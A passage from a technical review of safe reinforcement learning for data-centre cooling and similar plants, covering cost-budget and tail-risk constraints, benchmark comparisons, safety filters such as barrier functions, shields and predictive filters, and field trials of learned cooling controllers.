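zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Without discounting this is plain subtraction. Once z is negative, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward.

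This method enforces the limit on every run instead of on the average over runs. The coin-tossing policy would fail because it exceeds the budget on half of the days. However, the guarantee is exact only with an infinite penalty, and training needs a finite one, so a policy may still exceed the budget on a few days if it earns enough on the others. Sootla and colleagues also leave open how to prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reduces them by adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds.

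Tail-risk objectives keep an average but take it over the worst runs only. The most common is the conditional value at risk. At level 0.95, it is the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs. For a general level α and a run's total cost X, it equals the smallest value, over all choices of a threshold ν, of

ν + E[max(0, X − ν)]/(1 − α).

If a policy overheats for one step on each of 95 days and for 40 steps on each of another five, the mean is 2.95 steps per day, which meets the budget of three. The mean of the worst five days is 40 steps, more than three hours of overheating, so the policy would exceed a tail limit of 10. Tail limits can therefore rule out policies whose ordinary average hides a few days of severe overheating, but they need more data, because only five of the 100 runs contribute to the figure. A tail limit also still applies to an average, so a policy with 50 overheated steps on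 one day and none on the other 99 would meet a limit of 10.

### Violations in recent benchmarks

Tomilin and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of these methods. They used eight simulated robot tasks, such as reaching a goal without touching hazards or walking below a speed limit, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times on every task, for 500 million steps each time, with a cost budget of 25 per run. They called the result safe if the final average cost was below that budget.

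The table adds up their results over all 24 combinations of task and level. The P3O method raises its penalty weight while the policy is over budget. FOCOPS, a relative of constrained policy optimisation, limits how far each update can move the policy. CRPO improves the reward when the cost is within budget and otherwise lowers the cost.

| Method | Safe (of 24) | Best safe reward (of 24) | Highest average cost |
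|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3 | 2 | 1,245 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 | 418 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 | 25.3 |
| Multiplier with PID control | 19 | 1 | 26.5 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 | 36.3 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 6 | 1 | 481 |

The last column is at least as informative as the first. PID control failed five times, but never by more than 1.5. Small misses are expected because the method aims for 25 and so lands on either side of it. The fixed penalty and the method with the budget in the state failed by factors of more than ten. The plain multiplier was the most reliable, but with lower reward. In the easiest version of a task of pushing a block to a goal, it earned a reward of 27, whereas FOCOPS earned 64 and also stayed within budget.

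The budget-in-state method's poor result seems to depend heavily on γ, a setting in its budget rule. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, average costs on three tasks were between 84 and 102. At 0.999, all three tasks stayed within budget, but two had negative rewards. Costs were probably high at 0.95 because the formula divides by γ, which makes an unspent budget grow by about 5% at every step, so it seldom runs out.

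Final scores don't show whether a method exceeded its budget during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods throughout training on a task in which a humanoid robot had to walk below a speed limit. All four finished within budget, but three had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the budget itself. PID control reduced such violations compared with the plain multiplier on every task where either method had any.

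Spoor and colleagues got a less favourable result for PID control. On their four navigation tasks, again with two limits each, the plain multiplier met the limit in five of eight cases and PID control in four. On one task with a limit of 10, PID control ended at 27. They used a very small proportional gain and no derivative term, which may explain much of the difference. If so, an operator would still have to tune PID control, which is supposed to remove the need for tuning. In *CAPSULE* (2026), a Lagrangian method broke the limits more often than any other method on a one-legged hopping robot, and earned more reward by doing so.

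Most of these tasks bear little resemblance to running a factory or a power grid. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments that are closer, including generator scheduling, fuel blending and compressor maintenance. The best of the eight methods tested, a Lagrangian one, met the cost budget in five environments. Constrained policy optimisation met it in four, and the two weakest methods met it in one each. Some policies that looked acceptable in training had far higher costs in evaluation. Ramanujam and colleagues link the difficulties to on-or-off decisions. A slight change in a policy that makes such decisions can start a different batch or occupy a machine that another task needs. The cost then jumps, which gives misleading information to methods that improve a policy in small steps. Cooling plants also involve decisions of this kind, such as how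 many chillers to run.

The newest results are better on tasks with high-dimensional input. For any fixed policy, the mathematically best multiplier is zero if the policy is within budget and the highest allowed value if it is not. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the objective so that the best multiplier moves gradually. In tests based on a first-person video game, their policies met the budget in all six settings, and in several they earned more reward at a lower cost than human players. As in the other benchmarks, the budget limited only the mean cost.

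### What this gives an operator

A policy that has learned to avoid violations should propose fewer forbidden actions, so a safety filter has less to correct. Frequent corrections are undesirable even when each one is safe, because they replace the policy's learned choices with ones that may waste energy or slow the work. Constrained training also suits limits on averages or totals, such as a monthly energy allowance or a cap on how often a chiller may start, which are hard to enforce by checking one command at a time.

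A cost budget limits an average, so it cannot guarantee that any particular step will be safe. In many of these methods, the policy also samples its actions from a normal distribution, which gives every action in its range some probability, including the worst one. Operators can turn off this randomness after training and use the most likely action, but the average cost was measured with the randomness on. If training took place in simulation, that cost was also measured on a simulated plant, so model error can put the real plant over budget.

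For limits that must hold at every step, the filter may also be useful during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the filter blocks no more than it has to, a policy trained with it can eventually perform as well as one trained directly under hard constraints. In its experiments, even approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the policies matched or beat those from constrained training. Training this way requires a filter that can detect an unsafe action before it runs.

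## Checking and correcting each action before it runs

A safety filter sits between the policy and the equipment. At each step it receives the current state and the policy's proposed action, and either passes the action on or sends a different one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filter does not depend on how the policy works, so an operator can retrain the policy and keep the filter.

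The filter can check state limits only with a prediction. Krasowski and colleagues require that this check never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. Overcaution therefore reduces performance but not safety. The loss of performance can be large, as in their example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to stop a controller from taking an unsafe action. Suppose the controller chooses a cooling level between 0 and 1, any level of at least 0.45 is currently safe, and the policy favours 0.3. An action mask removes the levels below 0.45 before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy propose 0.3, then substitutes a safe action, which may be a random safe level or a fixed one such as full cooling. Projection also lets the policy propose 0.3, but substitutes the nearest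 safe level, 0.45.

Masking is easiest when the policy picks from a short list of actions. If it would run one, two or three pumps with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one pump is too few, the mask sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Continuous actions are harder to mask. The survey's own method maps the full range of actions onto a smaller safe range with the same centre. In the cooling example, the safe range is 0.45 to 0.55, so the mask would also forbid all the stronger cooling levels.

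A policy in training must try varied actions to find better ones, and each type of filter changes which actions it tries. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the policy tries the edge far more often than the interior. Replacing unsafe proposals with a fixed action concentrates trials on that action, while replacing them with random safe actions spreads trials over the whole safe range. Masking leaves the policy's exploration method unchanged but limits it to a smaller range.

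Krasowski and colleagues compared the three filters on two simulated balancing tasks, an upright pendulum and a drone moving in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten runs each and gave every filter the same set of safe states. The filtered controllers never broke a limit, but the unfiltered ones still broke limits after training had converged. On the drone task, random replacement gave the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection.

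With projection, small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, and moving several unsafe proposals in a row to the edge left very few safe actions for the next step. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the operator already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build it on.

That advice may not carry over to cooling plants. In both balancing tasks, the goal lies well inside the safe set, so a random safe action barely hurts performance. A cooling plant usually saves the most energy when it runs at its limit. Random cooling levels between 0.45 and 1 average about 0.73, so the average correction would use far more cooling than the 0.45 the hall needs.

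### Why checking the next step is not enough

An action can pass a check on the next reading and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a server hall has a limit of 27 °C and its cooling responds slowly, so the controller can change the rate of warming by at most 0.2 °C per step. The hall is at 26 °C and warming by 0.6 °C per step. The next reading will be 26.6 °C, which is within the limit. But even with the strongest cooling from now on, the two readings after that will be 27.0 and 27.2 °C.

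The filter must therefore keep the hall out of some states that are still within the limit. A hall warming by 0.6 °C per step will gain another 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2 °C before it stops warming, so it must be no warmer than 25.8 °C. The maximum is 26.4 °C at a rate of 0.4 °C per step and 26.8 °C at 0.2 °C per step. Only a hall that has stopped warming may be at 27 °C.

From each of those maximums, the strongest cooling leads exactly to the next one. The states at or below these maximums form an invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. If the system starts in the set and the filter passes only such actions, the system never leaves, because each step ends in a state where another such action is available.

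### Barrier functions

A barrier function h describes the safe set with a single number, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For a hall that responds immediately to cooling, h can simply be the remaining margin, 27 − T, where T is the temperature. At every step the filter requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − α)h(now),

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. A step may therefore use up at most a fraction α of the margin. With α = 0.3, a hall 1 °C below its limit may warm by at most 0.3 °C in the next step.

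The margin h can shrink towards zero, but a proof by induction shows that it never becomes negative. Suppose h is at least zero at some step. Since 1 − α is not negative, (1 − α)h is also at least zero, and the condition requires the next h to be at least that large. So if h starts at zero or above, it never drops below zero. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) also shows that applying the condition k times gives h ≥ (1 − α)ᵏh₀, where h₀ is the starting value.

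The parameter α determines how early the filter intervenes. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a filter with α = 1 only requires the next state to be safe, while one with α near 0 intervenes when the system is still far from the limit.

The proof assumes that in every safe state the equipment can carry out some action that satisfies the condition. The plain margin 27 − T does not meet this assumption in the slow hall, because the current action changes only the rate of warming and the filter cannot change the next reading. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a higher-order barrier function, which extends the condition to a quantity that the action affects. In the slow hall, it would limit the rate of warming to a fraction of the remaining margin.

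Several actions usually satisfy the condition. A barrier filter sends the one closest to the policy's proposal, so it is a form of projection.

### A server hall with a 27 °C limit

Suppose the hall responds immediately, and the filter's model is

T′ = T + 1.2 − 2u,

where T′ is the next temperature and u the cooling level. The servers warm the hall by 1.2 °C per step, and cooling removes 2u. The hall is at 26 °C, α is 0.3, and the policy always proposes u = 0.3. Without a filter, the temperature would rise by 0.6 °C per step and pass the limit on the second step.

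The current margin is 1 °C, so the next margin must be at least 0.7 °C, which means the next temperature can be at most 26.3 °C. Solving 27.2 − 2u ≤ 26.3 gives u ≥ 0.45, so the filter raises the cooling, u, to 0.45. For a current margin of h °C, the filter requires u ≥ 0.6 − 0.15h.

If the model is right, the temperature rises to 26.30, 26.51 and 26.66 °C, approaching 27 °C without reaching it. The corrections grow from 0.15 to 0.195 and then 0.227, because making only the smallest possible correction at each step leaves less margin for the next. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) addresses this weakness by also accounting for the later corrections that an action will cause.

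Now suppose that the cooling is weaker than the model assumes and removes only 1.5u.

| Step | Temperature before | Cooling sent | Predicted temperature | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.00 °C | 0.450 | 26.30 °C | 26.53 °C |
| 2 | 26.53 °C | 0.529 | 26.67 °C | 26.93 °C |
| 3 | 26.93 °C | 0.590 | 26.95 °C | 27.25 °C |

All three actions passed the check, but the hall still exceeded its limit on the third step. If the filter keeps applying the same rule, the temperature settles at about 28.3 °C.

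*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a bound on such overshoots. If model error can lower h by at most e per step, h never falls below −e/α. Here the error is 0.5u, which is 0.4 °C at a cooling level of 0.8. With α = 0.3, the bound is 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 °C, which matches the hall's final overshoot. A smaller α is more cautious inside the safe set, but it increases the overshoot because the filter also lets the hall return to the safe set more slowly. With α = 0.1, the same hall would settle at 31 °C.

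The filter can restore the guarantee by assuming the weakest cooling that the engineers consider possible. With a gain of 1.5, the condition becomes 27.2 − 1.5u ≤ 26.3, so the filter sends u = 0.6. The limit then holds for every true gain of 1.5 or more, if the servers give off no more heat than the model assumes and the equipment can deliver the cooling.

This protection can cool the hall more than necessary. If the true gain is 2, a cooling level of 0.6 removes the 1.2 °C that the servers add, so the hall stays at 26 °C instead of approaching 27 °C. Better measurements of the cooling equipment would let the operator run the hall somewhat closer to 27 °C.

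### Shields, reachability and predictive filters

The margin in the 27 °C example was easy to write down. For more complicated systems, engineers need a way to compute which states are safe.

Engineers can build a shield if the system has a finite number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment, and finds the states from which the controller can avoid violations whatever the environment does. The standard procedure starts with all states within the limits, removes those from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. In the slow hall, the first round removes the state of 27.0 °C and warming by 0.2 °C, the second removes 26.6 °C and warming by 0.4 °C, and the third removes 26.0 °C and warming by 0.6 °C.

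Shields can also work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of each action in each state, defined as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. In a simulated grid with slippery tiles beside lava, thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept violations low, while an unshielded policy continued to fall into the lava throughout training.

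Small risks accumulate from step to step, so a threshold on each decision does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee for the whole run that holds even if the model's probabilities are uncertain. It also proves that its shield always leaves the policy at least one action.

Using a shield is fast: even in the slowest tests in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), an average query took less than 4 milliseconds. The obstacle is the number of states, because Pranger and Könighofer's tool stores each one separately, which restricts it to small models. Engineers can shrink a model by keeping only the variables that matter for safety, but this takes expertise.

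Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes safe sets for continuous quantities such as temperature and speed. It works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance can force a violation, whatever the controller does. The remaining states are the largest safe set that the model allows. The calculation uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 31 points per variable, four variables need about 920,000 grid points and six need about 890 million. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables, while Krasowski and colleagues put it at four.

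Until recently, such calculations typically took minutes to hours, so engineers ran them once and stored the result. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a three-variable problem in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid and 0.22 seconds on a finer one. At these speeds, a controller could recompute the safe set whenever conditions change. Weekly and Bayen have not yet compared recomputing the set with using a stored one in a working safety filter. The amount of computation also still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

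Predictive filters avoid computing the full safe set. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that searches at each step for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposes. The plan must respect every limit for a fixed number of steps and end in a small set known to be invariant. The filter sends the first action and stores the rest of the plan. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it continues with the stored one.

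Suppose the slow hall is at 25.4 °C and warming by 0.4 °C per step, and the policy outputs an action that would let the rate rise to 0.6. The next reading will be 25.8 °C. From there, three steps of the strongest cooling give 26.4, 26.8 and 27.0 °C and stop the warming, so the filter accepts the action and stores those three steps. If the policy's next action would keep the rate at 0.6, every continuation would break the limit, so the filter sends the first stored cooling step instead.

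If the model is exact, the system always reaches the state the stored plan predicts, so one valid plan at the start guarantees safety from then on. Model error can make the real path drift from the plan, so the filter plans with tighter limits, leaving a margin that grows with each step ahead.

This approach requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, and the problem grows with the length of the plan. With a linear model and linear limits, it is a quadratic programme, a standard problem type that solvers handle well. A nonlinear model makes it much harder. Schoellig and colleagues describe a simpler variant, model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup policy from the next state instead of searching for a plan.

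| Method | Work beforehand | Work at each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Find the safe states of a finite model | Look up the permitted actions | Number of states |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Compute the safe set on a grid | Look up a stored value | More than about four to six variables |
| Barrier function | Find a valid function | Solve a small one-step problem | Finding the function, which often covers only part of the safe set |
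| Predictive filter | Find a small final safe set | Optimise a whole plan | Solving the problem in time |

### When no action passes

A filter may find no permitted action because the equipment is too weak. In the 27 °C example, the filter that assumes a gain of 1.5 requires cooling levels of 0.6, 0.66 and 0.702 in the first three steps if the true gain matches. If the equipment can only reach 0.7, the filter works for two steps and fails on the third. No choice of α would solve this, because full cooling removes 1.05 °C per step while the servers add 1.2 °C. Engineers can find this problem before deployment by checking the states at the edge of the safe set, where the example requires a cooling level of 0.8.

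Delays can cause the system to exceed a limit even if the filter always finds an action. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) lists solving the filter's optimisation and sending commands as common causes of delay. Suppose the original model is correct, with a gain of 2, but each command takes effect one step late. The policy's unfiltered command of 0.3 still applies during the first step, and the temperature goes to 26.60, 26.90 and 27.02 °C.

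If the delay is known, the filter can predict what the temperature will be when its command takes effect. It would predict 26.6 °C, send 0.54 instead of 0.45, and keep the hall within its limit. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* addresses delays that the model leaves out, which are harder to handle.

When no action passes the check, the filter still has to send a command. A predictive filter can use its stored plan, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the actions with the lowest risk, and other designs switch to another controller. Some systems always have a safe option. For example, *Differentiable Policy Transport over Multi-Layer Network Feasibility Geometry* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a network controller always has a feasible action, such as dropping traffic. A moving robot arm can't use an instant stop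 as its fallback, because it needs distance to brake.

Another approach is to let the filter exceed the limit by an amount ε, called slack, and add a penalty for ε to the quantity it minimises. If the filter minimises the squared correction plus ε² in the first step of the 27 °C example, it exceeds the permitted temperature of 26.3 °C by 0.06 °C, even though an action that meets the condition exists. This happens because ε² is almost zero when ε is very small. Adding a linear penalty of at least 0.15ε prevents it.

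Schoellig and colleagues explain that, for convex problems, a large enough linear penalty on slack makes the filter use it only when no action meets the original limits. Adding a quadratic term can discourage large violations. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) applies slack to predictive filters, so that they have a solution from any state and can bring the system back within its limits.

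### Training on the proposed or the executed action

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* notes that a policy that does not account for the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions. If the filter is in place during training, the learning algorithm must be set up to learn from either the proposed action or the one the filter sends. If the policy proposes a cooling level of 0.3 and the filter sends 0.45, the reward results from 0.45. But on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, assume that the policy chose the recorded action.

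In the drone task, Krasowski and colleagues compared recording the proposed action, the executed action, both, and the proposed action with a penalty for each intervention. With either replacement or projection, the penalty version earned the most reward and needed the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, which changes the action more. The researchers recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty, and recording the executed action only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions the current policy did not choose.

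*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why the penalty helps. In the cooling example, the filter turns every proposal below 0.45 into 0.45, so they all earn the same reward, and the policy can't learn from it that 0.44 is a better proposal than 0.1. A penalty equal to the squared correction is 0.0001 for 0.44 and 0.1225 for 0.1, which pushes the policy's proposals towards the safe range.

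Markgraf and colleagues also compared two places to put the filter during training. It can be part of the simulated plant, so the policy learns the filter's effects from experience, or part of the policy, so the training algorithm calculates how each correction changes with the proposed action. They tested both placements on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system.

For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, treating the filter as part of the simulated plant did clearly better than putting it inside the policy on three of the four tasks without a penalty for corrections. Some training runs with the filter inside the policy never converged. With penalties for corrections, the best version with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the simulated-plant version on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The two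 approaches are equivalent for one common type of algorithm that chooses actions at random. Treating the filter as part of the plant and penalizing corrections therefore seems the better default.

The size of the penalty still needs tuning. Large penalties sometimes hurt performance badly on the pendulum. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the reward for stochastic policies, which sample their actions at random. A cooling plant that saves the most energy at its temperature limit could have the same problem, since a policy that varies its actions near the limit will often trigger the filter and learn to stay further from the limit than necessary.

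## Predicting and discarding unsafe set-points in cooling plants

In the server-hall example, the safety filter's prediction took one line of arithmetic. A real cooling plant has dozens of sensors and a dozen or more settings that affect one another, so engineers need another way to make predictions. Luo and colleagues trained neural networks on the plant's own data and used the networks to discard risky set-points. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, corrected risky set-points using a heat-balance equation. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built the temperature limit into training and then sent the policy's commands to the equipment without a predictive check.

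Luo's and Zhan's teams tested on working plants, which is unusual. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Eighteen tested only in simulation, and five tested on physical hardware or at a production site.

### Screening 100,000 combinations of settings

The controller that Luo and colleagues described in 2022 chooses actions by search. Every five minutes it lists candidate actions, predicts what each would do, discards those that would violate a limit and normally sends the remaining one predicted to use the least energy. The team chose search over a policy network that proposes actions because it was hard to build a network whose outputs would satisfy all 59 action limits and 24 state limits.

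Even a coarse grid, with four values for each continuous setting, would give about 10 million combinations of the 12 settings. The program therefore fills in one setting at a time and drops combinations that already break an action limit before it adds the next. This leaves about 100,000 candidates, most of them close to the current settings, for fine adjustments, and a few further away. The program has one minute from receiving fresh readings to making a decision.

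Ten neural networks then assess each candidate. From 50 measurements and the 12 settings, each network predicts the energy use and the highest or lowest value that every limited quantity will reach in the next 15 minutes. The networks share one design but start from different random weights and see the training data in a different order. They tend to agree on situations that are common in the data and to disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. If μ is the mean of the ten predictions and σ their standard deviation, a candidate passes an upper limit u only if

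μ + ασ ≤ u.

Luo and colleagues set α to 1. If the chilled water may not exceed 10 °C, a candidate predicted at 9.4 ± 0.5 °C passes, because 9.4 + 0.5 = 9.9. A candidate predicted at 9.2 ± 1.0 °C fails even though its expected temperature is lower, because 9.2 + 1.0 = 10.2. With α = 0 both would pass, and with α = 2 neither would.

The controller applies the same caution to energy use. In 95% of decisions, it chooses, from the actions that pass the screen, the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation. In the other 5%, about 14 decisions a day, it chooses at random among those actions, favouring ones whose energy use might turn out to be low, to collect informative data. Because these exploratory actions must also pass the screen, the controller experiments with energy use without deliberately testing the limits.

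### How much the screen can promise

With α = 1, the safety margin is small. If prediction errors followed a bell curve and σ measured them accurately, an action that barely passed would break the limit 16% of the time. The candidate at 9.4 ± 0.5 °C would break it about 12% of the time. The true risk could be higher, because σ measures only how far the networks disagree. All ten learned from the same data, so if that data contains no heatwave, their predictions during a heatwave may all be wrong in the same direction.

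Choosing the candidate that uses the least energy among those that pass the screen adds to the risk. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 candidates would break the limit, and the screen rejects 99% of them. Only about one in 900 of the candidates that pass is then unsafe. But warmer water saves energy, so those 100 unsafe candidates will tend to be among the ones that use the least, and the controller will pick one far more often than once in 900 decisions.

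The prediction also ends after 15 minutes. The screen does not establish an invariant set, so an action can pass even if it makes a violation at 20 minutes unavoidable. In the trials, handwritten rules reduced this risk for the slowest decision, which was the number of chillers.

### Networks that ignored the set-points

A more basic fault of the early networks was that their predictions hardly changed when the settings did. They had learned from the old rule-based controller, which kept many settings constant, so they could predict the recorded temperatures and energy use well from the weather and the load alone. A screen can't work with such a network, because if every candidate gets the same predicted temperature, either all of them pass or none do.

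Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time. For example, they took a recorded situation, moved a chiller's set-point by 0.5 °F and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected. They collected a few dozen such relationships from engineers' knowledge and the plant's records. A model's average error on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

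To make the networks respond to the settings, the team cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and used different inputs for different groups of predictions. They accepted that some of these changes increased the ordinary prediction error. They also trained only on data from periods when the learned controller was running the plant, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. An operator who copies this design should therefore expect to collect training data during the first weeks of live control, with the weakest predictions at the start.

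The networks were also retrained every day on the latest data. This let them follow changes in the equipment, but it also changed the controller slightly each day, so a good record for one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

### Two three-month trials

Each trial lasted three months, and the learned controller and the old one ran the plant on alternate days. The team left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's choices still affected the plant. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads to calculate the savings of about 9% and 13%. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials, so an untuned plant might save more.

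The savings were largest in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days with high loads, the equipment runs close to its capacity, which leaves less room to optimize. Temperature limits are also hardest to keep in those conditions. Both trials took place between the cold and hot seasons, so they are weaker evidence about safety at a summer peak than about safety in general.

The paper reports safety results for one of the two trials. The learned controller met the state limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This is reassuring for a facility manager who was already content with the old controller, but it doesn't show that violations were rare enough for a plant with stricter requirements. The result also reflects the whole system, including the handwritten rules, the building's own safety checks and the people who could switch the controller off. Three months was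 too short to test these parts separately, so nobody knows how much screening out unsafe set-points contributed.

### Correcting set-points with a heat balance

Wang and colleagues simulated data halls in which a controller sets the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes. They first trained a policy whose reward included a penalty for overheating. The target temperature was 21 °C or slightly higher, and the limit was 32 °C. In the first 50 days, or 4,800 decisions, the policy could exceed the limit more than 1,000 times, sometimes by over 15 °C. The margin of about 11 °C did not prevent this because a policy that is still learning does not reliably hold its target.

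Their alternative, Safari, has two stages. The policy first learns to imitate the old controller from its records. From this starting point, it reached a steady reward in one test after about 50 days of further learning instead of about 400. Once the policy controls the hall, a model predicts the temperature that each proposed action would produce. If that temperature is above the limit, Safari makes the smallest change to the action that brings the predicted temperature back down to the limit, a step called projection.

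The simplest version of the model is a heat balance,

T = Tₛ + P/(kf),

where T is the hall's temperature, Tₛ the temperature of the supply air, P the heat from the servers in kilowatts, f the airflow in kilograms per second and k a constant. The equation says that the air warms up more if there is more heat or less air to carry it. Only k has to come from the records, and for air it is close to 1 in these units.

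Because the form of the equation is fixed, records of safe operation can be enough to predict unsafe conditions. Suppose the servers give off 100 kW and the old controller always kept the airflow between 8 and 12 kg/s, so the air warmed by 8.3 to 12.5 °C. The policy proposes an airflow of 5 kg/s with supply air at 15 °C. The heat balance predicts a rise of 100/5 = 20 °C, to 35 °C, so Safari rejects the action. It could raise the airflow to 5.9 kg/s, cool the supply air to 12 °C, or do some of each.

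A model without the equation might have learned a straight line through the same records. Between 8 and 12 kg/s the line is never wrong by more than about 0.4 °C, so the records give little reason to doubt it. But at 5 kg/s it predicts a rise of only 15.6 °C, to 30.6 °C, and would allow an action that overheats the hall by 3 °C. A neural network can learn more complicated curves, but it can't learn from safe records alone which curve stays accurate outside their range.

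Wang and colleagues tested this with a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences. Its average error was below 0.5 °C when its training data included random actions and the unsafe conditions they caused, but its errors were much larger when it had only the old controller's safe records. A heat-balance model fitted to those safe records had an average error below 0.9 °C. The network was therefore more accurate when trained on data from overheated halls, but operators don't want to overheat a hall to collect that data.

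The physical model also has limits, because it assumes that the air in the hall is well mixed and that the cooling units deliver the commanded airflow. If a clogged filter halves the airflow, the equation is still correct, but the program enters an airflow twice the actual value.

### Why some violations remained

The version based on the equation above assumes that the temperature settles within each 15-minute interval. It often doesn't, and this version still produced hundreds of violations in 50 days. A second version, which follows the temperature as it changes during the interval, produced five. Across two types of cooling system, the second version had 94.5% to 99% fewer violations than the policy with reward penalties.

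In those tests, the server load changed only at the start of each interval. Wang and colleagues then used a load record from a real data centre with 4,000 servers, where the load also changes within intervals. So they added a third version, which assumes the load will rise as steeply as it ever has in the records.

| Controller | Average total power | Violations | Three quarters of excesses were below |
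|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 110.7 kW | not given | not given |
| Reward penalty | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 7.13 °C |
| Heat balance, steady load | 81.3 kW | 42 | 1.31 °C |
| Heat balance, steepest recorded rise | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.73 °C |

The most cautious version used about 3% more power than the policy with penalties but had 99.5% fewer violations, which is a very good trade-off for a data centre. The 26% saving over the old controller deserves less weight, because that controller adjusted only the supply air temperature, while Safari also adjusted the airflow.

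Two design features probably account for many of the remaining violations. Projection stops as soon as the predicted temperature reaches 32 °C, so even a slight underestimate causes a violation. The prediction is also an average over the interval. If the hall warms steadily from 30 to 33.5 °C, the average is 31.75 °C and the filter accepts the action, although the hall ends the interval above its limit. A stricter limit inside the filter, such as 31 °C, would probably prevent most of the 18 violations while using slightly more energy.

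It would not guarantee that the method prevents every violation, because the steepest load rise came from four days of records and a future rise may be steeper. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random changes in server load make it difficult to guarantee zero violations. As a last defence, they suggest a standby cooling unit, outside the learned system, that starts when the hall gets close to its limit.

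They also dealt with halls where the air is not well mixed. Detailed airflow simulations can predict the temperature at each point, but they are too slow to run before every decision. The team therefore ran 96 simulations in advance, extracted five temperature patterns and approximated the temperatures in any new situation as a mixture of them, with an average error of about 0.5 °C. In a simulated hall with 299 servers, the better of two versions of their controller almost always kept the air from warming by more than the permitted 20 °C and used about 14% less power than a conventional controller.

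### Learning from records without trying actions

Zhan and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded operating data without trying any actions on the live system, in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. The rooms have 11 and 10 air-cooling units, and the policy sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit, up to 22 settings per room. The team did not use a simulator and trained on data recorded every five minutes, over 20 months in one room and 15 in the other.

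The temperature limit enters through the reward. The air in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air, should stay below 25 °C, and for each sensor that reads a temperature T the reward loses an amount proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − 25)).

The penalty is about 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. A cautious controller's records may contain no violations, in which case a penalty that applied only above 25 °C would be zero throughout the data and the policy could learn nothing from it. Because the smooth penalty also rises below 25 °C, the policy can learn from safe records that 24 °C is riskier than 22 °C. Like any penalty, however, it does not forbid 26 °C.

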